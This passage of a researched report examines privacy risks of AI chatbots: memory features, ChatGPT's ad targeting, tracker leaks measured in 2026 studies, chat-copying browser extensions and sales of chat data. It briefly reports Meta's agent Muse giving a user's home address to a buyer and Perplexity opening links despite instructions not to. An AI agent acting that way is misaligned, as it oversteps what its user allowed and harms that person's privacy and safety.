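Providers also keep data because of legal duties. They must keep some payment records and answer valid subpoenas, and OpenAI had to suspend its normal deletion of chats under a court order in its dispute with The New York Times. A provider can't avoid such orders, but it will have less to hand over if it keeps less.

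Model improvement is the most disputable reason. Training on real chats can improve answers for everyone, but providers usually exclude business customers' chats by default, which shows that they can run the service without training on every customer's chats. King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which paying organisations get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it. Payment alone doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI also trains by default on chats from people who pay for its personal plans.

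## Memory features and advertising

Stored chats have commercial uses besides training. An assistant that can draw on past conversations gives more useful answers, and a provider that sells advertising can use the same history to choose which ads a person sees.

### How memory works

A language model keeps nothing from one chat to the next, so the app around it has to supply any remembered facts in each later chat. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two ChatGPT settings for this. One covers saved memories, which are details a user has asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference. The other lets ChatGPT use past chats that the user never asked it to remember. OpenAI's example is someone who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

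ChatGPT's first memory feature, saved memories, recorded details only during a conversation, after a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI concedes that these memories tended to go stale. In April 2025 it added a process it calls dreaming, in which software goes through a user's chat history in the background and writes memories without any request. A reworked version followed in 2026. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own measurements, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%, so errors remain common.

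Suppose Joan keeps using a free ChatGPT account after her message of 4 January 2027, with both settings on. The table shows what such software could save from four of her conversations.

| Date | What Joan asks | What the software could save |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | A cheap meal plan and a letter to her lender | Has diabetes; has missed two mortgage payments |
| 19 January | How to sleep after a night shift | Works nights in a warehouse |
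| 2 February | What her car is worth | May sell her car |
| 20 February | How to word a thank-you note to her sister for a loan | Borrows from her sister |

On 1 March Joan asks for ideas for her sister's birthday present. The software searches its stored facts for anything relevant, finds that Joan is short of money, and adds this to the text the model receives with her question. The model suggests presents under $20, although Joan wrote nothing about money in that conversation.

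Joan had a separate reason for each of these remarks, and she never put them all in one message. Together they make up a profile of a night-shift worker with diabetes who is behind on her mortgage, borrows from family and may sell her car. Someone who broke into her account could read that profile in a minute instead of searching through months of chats.

Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that ChatGPT made from it, so Joan's diagnosis could remain in her profile after she deletes the conversation of 4 January. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the fact, and every other source that contains it, such as archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Saved facts can also become outdated. If Joan catches up on her mortgage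 in May, the assistant may still treat her as someone in arrears.

### What else feeds the profile

OpenAI lets some users extend ChatGPT's memory beyond their chats. Computer History, an optional feature released for Macs in August 2026, records activity in the apps and websites the user approves. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it logs clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, then turns them into text summaries and memory files on the computer. ChatGPT can use these files when it answers.

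The technology site MacStories (2026) published one of the entries. The entry recorded that the user had been writing an article in a note-taking app, had looked up documentation in a browser and exchanged messages with another person, whose name it included. Such a file can therefore contain facts about people who never chose to use the feature.

Computer History is off by default and works only with memory switched on, according to OpenAI's release notes. It is available only on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, so Joan, who is on the Free plan, can't use it. Those three plans carry no ads, so at present Computer History can add to a person's profile without influencing the ads they see.

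Connected accounts are another source. *AI Agents' Access to Personal Information Raises Privacy Concerns* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, work better the more they know. It gives the example of Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, who let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address, and the buyer arrived late at night. Meta told Robb that the cause was a permission he had granted when he first connected the agent. An agent can thus disclose stored information without anyone selling or stealing it.

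### How ChatGPT chooses ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, at first for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan or Go, a cheap paid plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the move into 31 European countries in August. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

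The labeled ad appears below the answer. To choose it, OpenAI's system considers the subject and intent of the current conversation, each ad's text and landing page (the page that opens when someone clicks), and the advertiser's targeting choices, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Advertisers can also supply context hints, short descriptions of when an ad would be relevant. If several ads qualify, OpenAI ranks them by relevance, the advertisers' bids and other factors. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that advertisers can't see the search queries OpenAI's system writes to match ads to conversations, and that OpenAI plans no reports on individual prompts.

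If ad personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats, memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Personalisation is on by default where OpenAI offers it, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026). A message Joan sent in January about missed payments could therefore make a loan ad more likely when she asks in February what her car is worth. If she turns personalisation off, she still sees ads, but only her current conversation, general location and language influence them. OpenAI does not yet offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

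OpenAI shows no ads in temporary chats or in accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. It also keeps ads away from sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics." These examples do not include money troubles. OpenAI's February announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), excluded ads from "sensitive or regulated topics", which might have covered a conversation about a mortgage. The current wording leaves out "regulated", and OpenAI now accepts some advertisers from health and financial services if they meet its criteria.

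The exclusion limits where an ad can appear. It should keep ads away from Joan's question about diabetes, but OpenAI does not say in its FAQ whether a fact from a health conversation can influence the ad she sees in a later chat about recipes. It is therefore unclear whether the exclusion would prevent King's scenario, in which a request for low-sugar recipes leads to ads for medication.

### What advertisers send to OpenAI

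Advertisers can upload lists of customers or prospects by email address, phone number or Android advertising identifier. OpenAI checks which entries belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then show its ads only to those people, exclude them, or bid up to ten times as much to reach them. Advertisers can target a list only if it has at least 25,000 matched users, and OpenAI does not reveal which individuals matched, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours. LiveRamp, which helps businesses match customer data across advertising platforms, is also preparing to bring such data to ChatGPT ads, according to a press report cited in Osmundson (2026), *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting*.

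OpenAI also receives information about what people do after clicking an ad. According to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*, it adds a code to the landing page's address, and the advertiser can send the code back when the person buys something or fills in a form. When the code is missing, the advertiser's site can send a scrambled version of the person's contact details instead. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI added purchase information to the data listed in its US privacy policy, according to PPC Land (2026).

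Some of this information reaches OpenAI without any click. Security researcher Buchodi (2026) describes how in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*. While a person uses ChatGPT, their browser stores an identifier linked to their account. Advertisers can install OpenAI code called a pixel on their websites. When the person later opens one of those sites, the browser sends OpenAI the identifier and data about the page. On Buchodi's phone, this happened with 12 commercial websites. In a wider sample of traffic, the page addresses sent to OpenAI included a medical condition, a debt service and an intake form for a lawsuit.

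Buchodi observed this mechanism in Chrome on Android, but browsers on iPhones block it, and only about one ChatGPT session in five created the link. The test shows that OpenAI can connect a website visit to an account, but not that it uses the visit to choose ads. OpenAI's *Conversions API*, a guide to a different route by which advertisers' servers report purchases, says the company does not currently use that data to personalise anything for individual users. All this data goes to OpenAI, whereas some trackers on chatbot sites send data to other companies.

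### Meta AI, Copilot, Gemini and Claude

Zoltan compared the assistants' advertising in early December 2026, using the companies' own pages and news reports. The table gives the main findings.

| Assistant | Ads in the chat | What can influence the ads | How to limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Free and Go) | Yes | Current chat; with personalisation, also past chats, memory and ad clicks | Turn off personalisation |
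| Copilot (without Microsoft 365) | Yes | Current chat; with personalisation, also chat history, memories and other Microsoft data | Turn off personalisation |
| Meta AI | No, but chats shape ads on Facebook and Instagram | Typed and spoken chats, except on listed sensitive topics | No switch |
| Gemini app | No | Google does not use chats for ads by default | Keep Gemini chats unconnected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search |
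| Claude | No | Anthropic pledged in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads | – |

Unlike OpenAI, Meta uses chats to target ads on another service. Someone who tells Meta AI about a house move might later see furniture ads on Instagram. Meta says it leaves some sensitive subjects, such as health, politics and religion, out of this targeting, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. Joan's diabetes should therefore not affect the ads she sees, but her missed payments might bring loan offers. Meta does not use chats this way in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

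The Gemini app has no ads, but that may change soon. Google has posted a job for someone to introduce ads to the app, and it already places them in its search engine's AI answers.

### What a click reveals

OpenAI tells users that advertisers do not have access to their chats, chat histories or memories, and nothing in its documents contradicts this. But an advertiser can still learn something about a conversation by targeting an ad at people who discuss a particular subject and seeing who clicks.

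A loan company looking for homeowners in arrears could set up one ad group, OpenAI's name for a set of related ads, for people behind on their mortgage and another for people planning a renovation. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* recommends separate groups when customers' needs call for different messages or landing pages, and gives the example of a plumber who separates emergency repairs from preventive maintenance. The loan company could write different context hints for each group. It could also have OpenAI automatically add the ad group's number to the landing page's address, a feature that Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Updates* describes.

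When Joan clicks, the company's website receives the number of the arrears group and her IP address, which a browser sends to every site it visits. If she then fills in an enquiry form, the company can store her name next to "behind on mortgage." OpenAI's statement that advertisers never receive names or IP addresses is still accurate about what OpenAI itself hands over, because the IP address comes from Joan's browser and her name comes from the form.

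How much the click reveals depends on how precisely OpenAI matches ads to conversations. Let p be the share of users who are in arrears, a the chance that one of them sees the ad and clicks it, and b the same chance for anyone else. Then:

P(in arrears | clicked) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose p is 2% and a is 1 in 100. If b is 1 in 10,000, a person who clicks has a 67% chance of being in arrears. With looser matching, where b is 1 in 1,000, the chance falls to 17%, still more than eight times the original 2%.

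An ad next to search results works in much the same way. If it reads "Behind on your mortgage?", Joan can also tell what her click reveals. The problem is worse when the text is bland, such as "Simple loans for homeowners", and only the hidden hint mentions arrears. ChatGPT's "About this ad" option explains why a person is seeing an ad, but Joan would have to open it before clicking.

Joseph Cox, a reporter at the news site 404 Media, tested the system by buying two ads aimed at people who ask about privacy, including the privacy of ChatGPT itself (Cox, 2026, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*). The ads ran with text telling readers that OpenAI hires people to read chats. The test shows that an outsider can aim an ad at a subject of conversation, but it does not show how many of the people who saw the ads had discussed that subject.

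OpenAI can reply that hints are not exact targeting rules, that it reviews ads before they run, that it keeps them away from health and politics, and that it reports only totals. These protections work well for people who see an ad and ignore it. The minimum of 25,000 users also stops an advertiser from aiming a campaign at one person or a small group. But the protections do little for people who click, because a company can identify a visitor on its own website however large the audience was. The exclusion of health topics would protect Joan's diagnosis if OpenAI's filter recognised the topic, but it does not clearly cover her debts.

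A more recent product may weaken the assurance even for people who don't click. In October 2026 the advertising company StackAdapt announced that its customers could show further ads, on streaming television and ordinary websites, to people who had viewed one of their ads in ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, points out that a view happens entirely inside OpenAI's product and that StackAdapt did not explain how it matches the view to a person. If it matches individuals, more than aggregate data about who saw an ad is leaving ChatGPT.

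### Profiles inside the company and outside it

The companies document their own in-house profiling of users. OpenAI lets users view the topics it uses to choose their ads, and Meta uses what people tell its assistant to decide what they see on its other services. Both practices treat people differently according to traits that appear in their chats. Nissenbaum's five parameters don't capture this kind of reuse, since the conversation never has to leave the company.

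There is no comparable evidence that a provider passes these profiles to insurers or lenders. OpenAI says it never sells user data to advertisers. It does share some data with social networks and advertising platforms to promote its own products. This data includes cookie identifiers, IP addresses, scrambled email addresses and whether someone has signed up for the free plan. OpenAI says it does not share conversations or uploaded files for this purpose, and users can opt out of the sharing.

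A lender can still obtain information as an advertiser. Buchodi found credit and lending companies among those that use OpenAI's pixel. Such a company could learn from Joan's click on a well-targeted ad that she is in difficulty, and use that to set her interest rate. Neither the companies' documents nor the reporting on their ads shows that any lender has done this.

### The case for memory and ad funding

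Memory saves people from explaining themselves repeatedly. Joan can ask for a dinner recipe and get one that suits her diabetes, and most of the disabled people whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed welcomed this kind of help. Privacy protections can limit it. Apple handles many AI requests on the user's own device and says it uses data sent to its servers only to answer the request. Axios notes that this limits how much of a person's history Apple can use for personalisation.

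Advertising funds access for people who can't or won't subscribe. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) argues that ads help keep the free plan available to more than a billion weekly users. Someone who has missed two mortgage payments would clearly benefit, since the cheapest general plan without ads costs $20 a month. A relevant ad might also lead them to a good debt adviser they would not have found otherwise. Free plan users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features.

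The objection is that the incentives get worse as the business grows. By the end of August 2026, ChatGPT ads were bringing in $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar per weekly user. OpenAI can increase that figure by showing more ads or by making each ad more valuable, which is easier when it knows more about its users. Bids also influence which ad comes first, so an expensive lender that profits from people in trouble may be able to outbid a charity that offers free advice.

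Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, warned that commercial pressure would push the company further into advertising, and compared its course to Facebook's. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, expects that companies without strong privacy rules will find the temptation to profit from what they know about users "hard to resist." OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but it gave no figures, and trust measures can't reflect data flows that users don't know about.

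A company can fund a free assistant with ads without keeping a standing profile of each user. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI already sells ads based on the current chat, general location and language. Such ads may earn less, and a click on one can still reveal the topic of the chat. But what Joan wrote about her mortgage in January would not affect the ads she sees in March.

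## Measurements of data sent from chatbot sites to trackers

Like most websites, chatbot sites contain trackers, which can send chat data to advertising companies even if the site shows no ads. In 2026, three research teams recorded the traffic leaving chatbot sites and searched it for pieces of their own test conversations.

### How a chat title reaches a tracker

Companies install trackers such as Google Analytics and the Meta Pixel to count visits and learn which ads lead to sales. When someone opens a page, the tracker sends the page's title and web address to the firm that runs the tracker, usually with a cookie, an identifier stored in the visitor's browser. On a shop's site, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes".

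Each conversation on a chatbot site has its own page, and the software titles the page based on what the user typed. After Joan asks for her meal plan and her letter, the title might be "Diabetes meals and missed mortgage payments". The tracker sends this title just as it would send the name of a shoe on a shopping site.

The title can also become linked to Joan's name, as Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027) explain in *Penny for Your Prompts*. When she creates her account, the tracker copies her email address from the sign-up form. When she later sends her message, the tracker sends the title to the same firm with the same cookie, so the firm can match the two. Many trackers send a hash of the email address, a code computed from it, but this doesn't make Joan anonymous. The same address always produces the same code, so an advertising platform that knows her address can compute the code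 itself, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*.

Bekos and colleagues used a modified browser that logs what a page's code does to see what each tracker read on nine general-purpose chatbot sites. Google Analytics and the Meta Pixel read the page's title. Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay tool that records visits for a site's staff to play back, read the whole page's text, including what the user had typed into the message box. You.com put the user's prompt in the page's web address, so any tracker that read the address received the prompt.

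Six of the nine sites leaked part of the conversation as soon as the user sent a message. All nine leaked part of it when the user returned to an earlier conversation, because that conversation already had a title and the trackers recorded the switch as a visit to a new page. On Writesonic, even deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

### How the three teams tested

Bekos and colleagues covered the most services. In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues sent each chatbot one sensitive prompt and compared normal chats with private ones. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues tested fewer services under more conditions. Most of that team works at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, which had published first results on four assistants on the website LeakyLM in May 2026.

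| | Bekos and colleagues | Jazlan and colleagues | Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 42 websites: 25 general-purpose, 17 for education, health or law | 20 websites | 9 websites and 8 Android apps |
| Date and place | 6–20 May 2026, eastern US | Spring 2026 | May 2026, Spain |
| Test prompts | Ordinary and sensitive, such as the weather and finding a dentist | "pregnancy test near me" | Health questions |
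| Conditions compared | Gmail or another email address | Normal or private chat | Cookie choice, account type, sharing |
| Main result | 21 sent titles to trackers; 9 sent verbatim prompts | 17 contacted a third party; 3 sent readable conversation text to a session-replay service | 6 websites and 3 apps sent conversation data to third parties |

### Titles, prompts and replies

Of the 25 general-purpose sites that Bekos and colleagues tested, 13, including ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Character.AI, sent conversation titles to trackers. Writesonic, You.com, ZenoChat and Kimi also sent the user's exact words. Each time a user submitted a prompt, You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it.

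Among the specialised services, eight sent titles to trackers and five sent prompts. The counts include the search tool iAsk twice because the researchers tested its study and companion modes separately. The companion mode was the only one of seven health services that sent conversation content to trackers. Its test prompt described anxiety and trouble sleeping, and it sent the email address unhashed. The other six health services also contacted trackers, but the researchers did not find titles or prompts in that traffic.

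Google received the most conversation data from the general-purpose sites, with 230 separate requests from eight of them. Meta received about 55, also from eight sites. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, came third.

Session replay can give a tracker the conversation itself rather than the summary a title provides. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Microsoft Clarity the exact prompt and readable parts of the chatbot's reply. Clarity also captured the user's name and email address because the page displayed them. If Joan used one of these sites, Clarity could receive her letter to the lender as it appeared on the screen.

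Genspark also sent the full prompt to Google Maps to draw a map of places selling pregnancy tests. This served the user's request, but the site could have sent Google only the coordinates. Microsoft's Copilot uses Clarity too, but the team found no readable conversation text in that traffic.

### Addresses and public links

The web addresses of conversations leaked more widely than their text. Jazlan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 chatbots sent a conversation's address or identifying number to at least one outside company. A company that receives the address can read the chat if the conversation is open to anyone with the link, but it learns little if only the owner can open it, as is normally the case with ChatGPT and Claude.

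According to LeakyLM, anyone with the link could by default open Grok conversations and those of people who used Perplexity without an account. Both services sent these links to Meta, although Perplexity stopped in April 2026. The blogger ndurner objected in *LeakyLM*, a post named after the website, that the Madrid team had overdramatised its findings, since only Grok and some Perplexity set-ups could expose chats in this way. The objection is right about ChatGPT and Claude links. But LeakyLM also reported that ChatGPT sent conversation titles to Google Analytics, and a title such as "Diabetes meals and missed mortgage payments" can reveal details of a user's health and finances even to someone who can't open the chat.

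Sharing a conversation exposes more of it. On all nine services that Oliveira and colleagues tested, anyone with the link could read a shared chat without logging in, and trackers from nine companies ran on the pages displaying these chats. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that Grok's shared pages sent Google, Meta and TikTok a screenshot of the conversation and the latest prompt.

The researchers planted test links in Grok chats to find out whether anyone opens these conversations. Over the following hours and days, the links received 70 visits from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries. The test shows that the contents of the chats were transmitted, but it doesn't identify the visitors. Some visits may have come from Grok's own software, since Perplexity, another assistant, repeatedly opened test links even when the prompt told it not to. The researchers say they have no evidence that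 the trackers' owners read the conversations.

### Tying a conversation to a person

Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked conversation content in Bekos and colleagues' test, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker. For eight of the 13, the same company received both.

| What the team observed | Sites |
|---|---|
| Email and conversation in the same request | Writesonic, You.com |
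| Separate requests to one company, with a shared identifier | ChatOn, DeepSeek, Manus, ZenoChat |
| Separate requests to one company, without a shared identifier | Kimi, PolyBuzz |
| Email and conversation sent to different companies | ChatGPT, Character.AI, QuillBot |
| No email sent | Genspark, Grok |

Even Kimi and PolyBuzz users might not stay anonymous, because the recipient could match the two requests by IP address or browser settings. All eight specialised services that leaked titles also sent the user's email address, and for seven of them one company received both. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and email address together in one request to Meta and in another to ByteDance.

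Meta's trackers also send a cookie that can link visits to a person's existing profile. A user of Genspark, which sent Meta titles but no email address, could therefore still be identifiable to Meta.

### Cookies, subscriptions and private modes

Rejecting cookies reduces tracking but often doesn't end it. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the Madrid tests, the sites still contacted 80.8% of the third-party services after the user refused non-essential cookies, though many of those services never received conversation data. On Claude, refusing cookies stopped the Meta Pixel and the forwarding of data to eleven advertising and marketing platforms. But Intercom, which supplies Claude's customer-support window, still received the address of the open conversation about every two minutes. On Grok, refusing cookies stopped the trackers from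 Meta and TikTok but not Google Analytics.

Paying for a subscription made no clear difference to the data sent to trackers. Ad blockers offer only partial protection, since some sites send data to their own servers and forward it from there, where the blocker can't stop it. Grok sent the web addresses and titles of conversations to Meta and TikTok in this way once a user had accepted cookies and sent three messages.

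Private modes reduced data sharing the most. Seven of the chatbots that Jazlan and colleagues tested offered one: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Qwen Chat and Mistral. In private chats, the team found no conversation content, names or email addresses going to any third party. Five of the seven still contacted third parties, but only Datadog, Mapbox and Google.

The researchers counted 13 pairings of a chatbot with an outside web domain in private chats, compared with 178 in normal chats. Only the count for normal chats covers all 20 chatbots, so the comparison exaggerates the drop. The researchers also began recording only after the private chat had started, so they would have missed an email address that a tracker collected at login.

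The Madrid team warned on LeakyLM that data reached trackers whether or not people used private or incognito mode. Its tables of leaks separate results by cookie choice and account type but not by whether the chat was private, so Jazlan and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence, though it covers only one session per chatbot. The notices shown when a user opens a private chat cover storage, training and personalisation but mostly omit tracking, so a provider could add trackers to private chats without breaking the promises in those notices.

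### Why the counts differ

Jazlan and colleagues counted any chatbot that contacted an outside company (17 of 20), while Bekos and colleagues counted only sites that sent out a whole conversation title (21 of 42), so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Whether Gemini counts as leaking data depends on the definition of a third party. It sends conversation titles to Google Analytics, which Google also owns. Bekos and Jazlan did not count such transfers, but Oliveira and colleagues did, so only their Madrid study lists Gemini among the leaking services. The titles stay within Google, but moving them from a chat service to a tool for measuring website visits is a secondary use.

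Location and timing probably explain some of the other differences. Bekos and colleagues, testing from the United States, saw ChatGPT send titles to Meta and email addresses to Google. The Madrid team saw it send titles to Google Analytics but found no active Meta tracker, and suggested that location or account type might determine which trackers run. Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude sent titles to Intercom. The two later studies don't list Claude among the services that leaked titles, so Anthropic may have changed its settings since then.

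Search methods also affect what a study finds. SeaArt sent readable conversations to Clarity in Jazlan and colleagues' test but does not appear on Bekos and colleagues' list. Jazlan and colleagues decompressed and decoded the traffic before searching it, which may have revealed text that a search for the complete prompt would miss. But they recorded only one exchange per chat, so they could have missed cases like ChatOn, where Bekos and colleagues saw the title sent only when the user returned to an earlier conversation.

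These figures count a small site as much as ChatGPT, so they don't measure the share of users affected. Bekos and colleagues tested assistants from five of the six large companies in King and colleagues' study and found title leaks at only one, OpenAI, which then removed the trackers. The other leaks were on less popular services, where users may have less reason to expect them.

### After the data arrive

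Recorded traffic is strong evidence of what left a site, who received it and which identifiers went with it. When someone accepted cookies on Writesonic in May 2026, their conversation went to another company along with an email address, so two of the five links between a confidence and a harm were very likely in place.

Browser traffic can't show whether the recipient stored the title, added it to the person's profile, used it to choose ads or sold it. Bekos and colleagues name advertising, analytics, marketing and support companies as recipients, but no insurers or lenders. These companies differ in what they could do with a title. Intercom supplies software to the chatbot's owner, while Google and Meta run advertising businesses and can recognise the same person on many other sites.

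Bekos and colleagues think the trackers capture conversations inadvertently, because their makers designed them for ordinary web pages. On the nine sites, the trackers read titles by the same methods they use elsewhere, which supports this view. Intent matters more for blame than for risk, because a title is just as readable whether or not it was sent on purpose.

The researchers may also have missed some transfers. The evidence that Claude forwards data to the eleven platforms comes partly from settings that the Madrid team found in the site's code. These settings list the user's email address among the data to send to Meta and block the conversation title, but nobody outside the companies can see the data arrive.

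### Responses from companies and lawsuits

OpenAI and xAI removed the trackers that had collected conversation data on ChatGPT and Grok while Bekos and colleagues were still doing their study. After Bekos's team contacted the other companies, TheLawGPT changed its tracker's settings to stop the leak. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the findings to their staff, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged receiving them. The Madrid team notified xAI on 17 April 2026 that Grok's conversation links were public. The team had received no reply by September, and the links were still public on the 10th.

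The Madrid researchers also reported their findings to data protection authorities in the EU and the UK. On 27 May, Spain's authority cited the work and asked for the subject to go before the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national regulators meet.

Privacy policies gave users little warning. Eight of the 20 that Jazlan and colleagues read named none of the outside companies they had observed. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but left out Clarity, which had received readable conversations. Guillermo Suárez-Tangil, one of the researchers, objects in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) that the policies mention trackers and "business partners" without clearly telling users that conversations are among the data shared. OpenAI added a passage on third-party trackers to its policy on 15 August 2026, though the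 researchers don't know whether their work prompted it.

In the United States, a plaintiff filed a class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google on 31 March 2026, and three days later Perplexity stopped sending conversation addresses to Meta. Another class action accuses OpenAI of disclosing ChatGPT users' queries, chat topics and email-linked identifiers to Meta and Google through their trackers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms under which prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". Accepting terms would not by itself satisfy the 1973 HEW committee's rule.

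Two rulings about Meta's trackers on other websites suggest that these cases may depend on what the tracker received. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over the state motor vehicle department's website because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta obtained personal or embarrassing information. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a federal judge in California let Facebook users sue as four classes over the alleged collection of their health information through healthcare providers' websites. That decision does not establish that Meta broke the law. A chat title that names an illness looks more like the healthcare data than like a visit to the motor vehicle department's website, so recorded traffic of the kind these researchers collected could be important evidence.

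## Chat records sold or leaked, and their value to fraudsters

A tracker on a chatbot site usually receives a conversation's title. Other outsiders have obtained whole conversations, sometimes by paying for them.

### Browser extensions that copied chats

The best-documented case involves Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension that people install to hide their internet address. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that this extension and seven others from the same publisher had been copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants since 9 July 2025. Together the eight extensions had about 8 million users on Chrome and Edge.

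When a user opened an assistant's website, the extension inserted a script into the page. The script replaced the two browser functions web pages use to exchange data with a server, so every prompt and reply passed through it. The extension then sent the text, the time and a conversation identifier to Urban VPN's servers. It did this even when the VPN was disconnected, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. A temporary chat would probably not have helped, because the script read the messages in the browser and did not need the provider's stored copy.

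People who had installed Urban VPN's extension before July 2025 received the new code in an automatic update. The notice shown to new users described the processing of AI chats as a protective feature. But the privacy policy disclosed that Urban VPN shared prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" and passed browsing data to an affiliate, BiScience, which Koi identifies as a data broker.

Koi's analysis of the code is strong evidence that the extensions copied chats, and Urban VPN's own policy is good evidence that the data was passed on. Koi did not identify any buyer. The figure of 8 million counts everyone who had the extensions, including people who never used an AI assistant.

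Urban VPN had not answered CyberInsider's request for comment by the time of publication. By 18 December all four Chrome versions were gone from Google's store, but the Edge versions were still available, according to The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025). The security company Malwarebytes calls such cases a grey area in *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025), because the publisher technically discloses the collection but few people would knowingly agree to it.

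Other extensions were plainly malicious. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes two, with 900,000 users between them, that asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable data" and then sent complete conversations to the attackers' servers about every 30 minutes. Microsoft found that the people behind look-alike AI extensions had studied a legitimate one, AITOPIA, to imitate its branding and permission requests. The security company Expel reports in *On the radar* that it handled several dozen incidents involving chat-copying extensions in one month.

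Some established companies collect chats in a similar way. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Similarweb's extension, which has a million users, became able to monitor AI conversations in May 2025, and that a pop-up added in January 2026 disclosed this explicitly. Notebookcheck (2026) describes ad blockers that recorded up to 10,000 characters of each prompt and 30,000 of each reply. Their consent option offered "Enhanced Protection" without mentioning AI chats.

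### Companies that sell access to prompts

Brands want to know what people ask AI assistants, just as they want to know what people search for online. A new kind of marketing firm sells them this information. One of the largest, Profound, raised $96 million in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Profound advertises its Prompt Volumes product as a dataset of more than 400 million real conversations, which customers can break down by gender, age group and household income.

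Profound says in its *FAQ* (2026) that it licenses the data from "double opt-in" consumer panels, whose members agree to have their behaviour tracked. The FAQ puts the supply at tens of millions of prompts a month, whereas the company's advertisement says the dataset grows by 150 million conversations a month. In Digiday's *Marketers have a new audience to worry about*, Profound's chief executive, James Cadwallader, would not name the sources but said they were opt-in and complied with privacy law.

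Profound's own marketing shows that it sells information drawn from chats, but it is much less clear that this exposes individuals. Profound promises in *Track what real users are asking* that it aggregates all prompts and removes personal information from them. If so, a fraudster could learn from the product that many people in a certain income group ask about missed mortgage payments, but couldn't get a list of those people.

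SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages*, which summarises reporting by The Register, describes a database with weaker protection. Lee Dryburgh, an AI expert, ran 205 searches on a venture-backed platform that helps brands appear in AI answers. They returned about 490 different prompts from at least 435 users, in 20 sensitive categories that included medical diagnoses, financial hardship and immigration status. The platform had replaced users' names with codes but left the text intact, so some prompts still contained names and birth dates. Some healthcare workers had pasted in details of patients, who could not have consented to the collection even if the workers had joined a panel.

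SC Media does not name the platform, so we can't attribute the finding to Profound or any other company. Dryburgh also searched for sensitive material, so the 490 prompts don't show how common it is. They do show that a customer could read what individual users had confided. With little more than one prompt per user, they don't show whether a customer could follow one person through many conversations, which would make that person much easier to identify.

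### The sale of Character.AI's chats

In the largest sale, the seller is an AI provider. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It offered its app for sale together with users' accounts and chat histories. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

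Smirks and Pangs was formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made disclosure a condition of the auction, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

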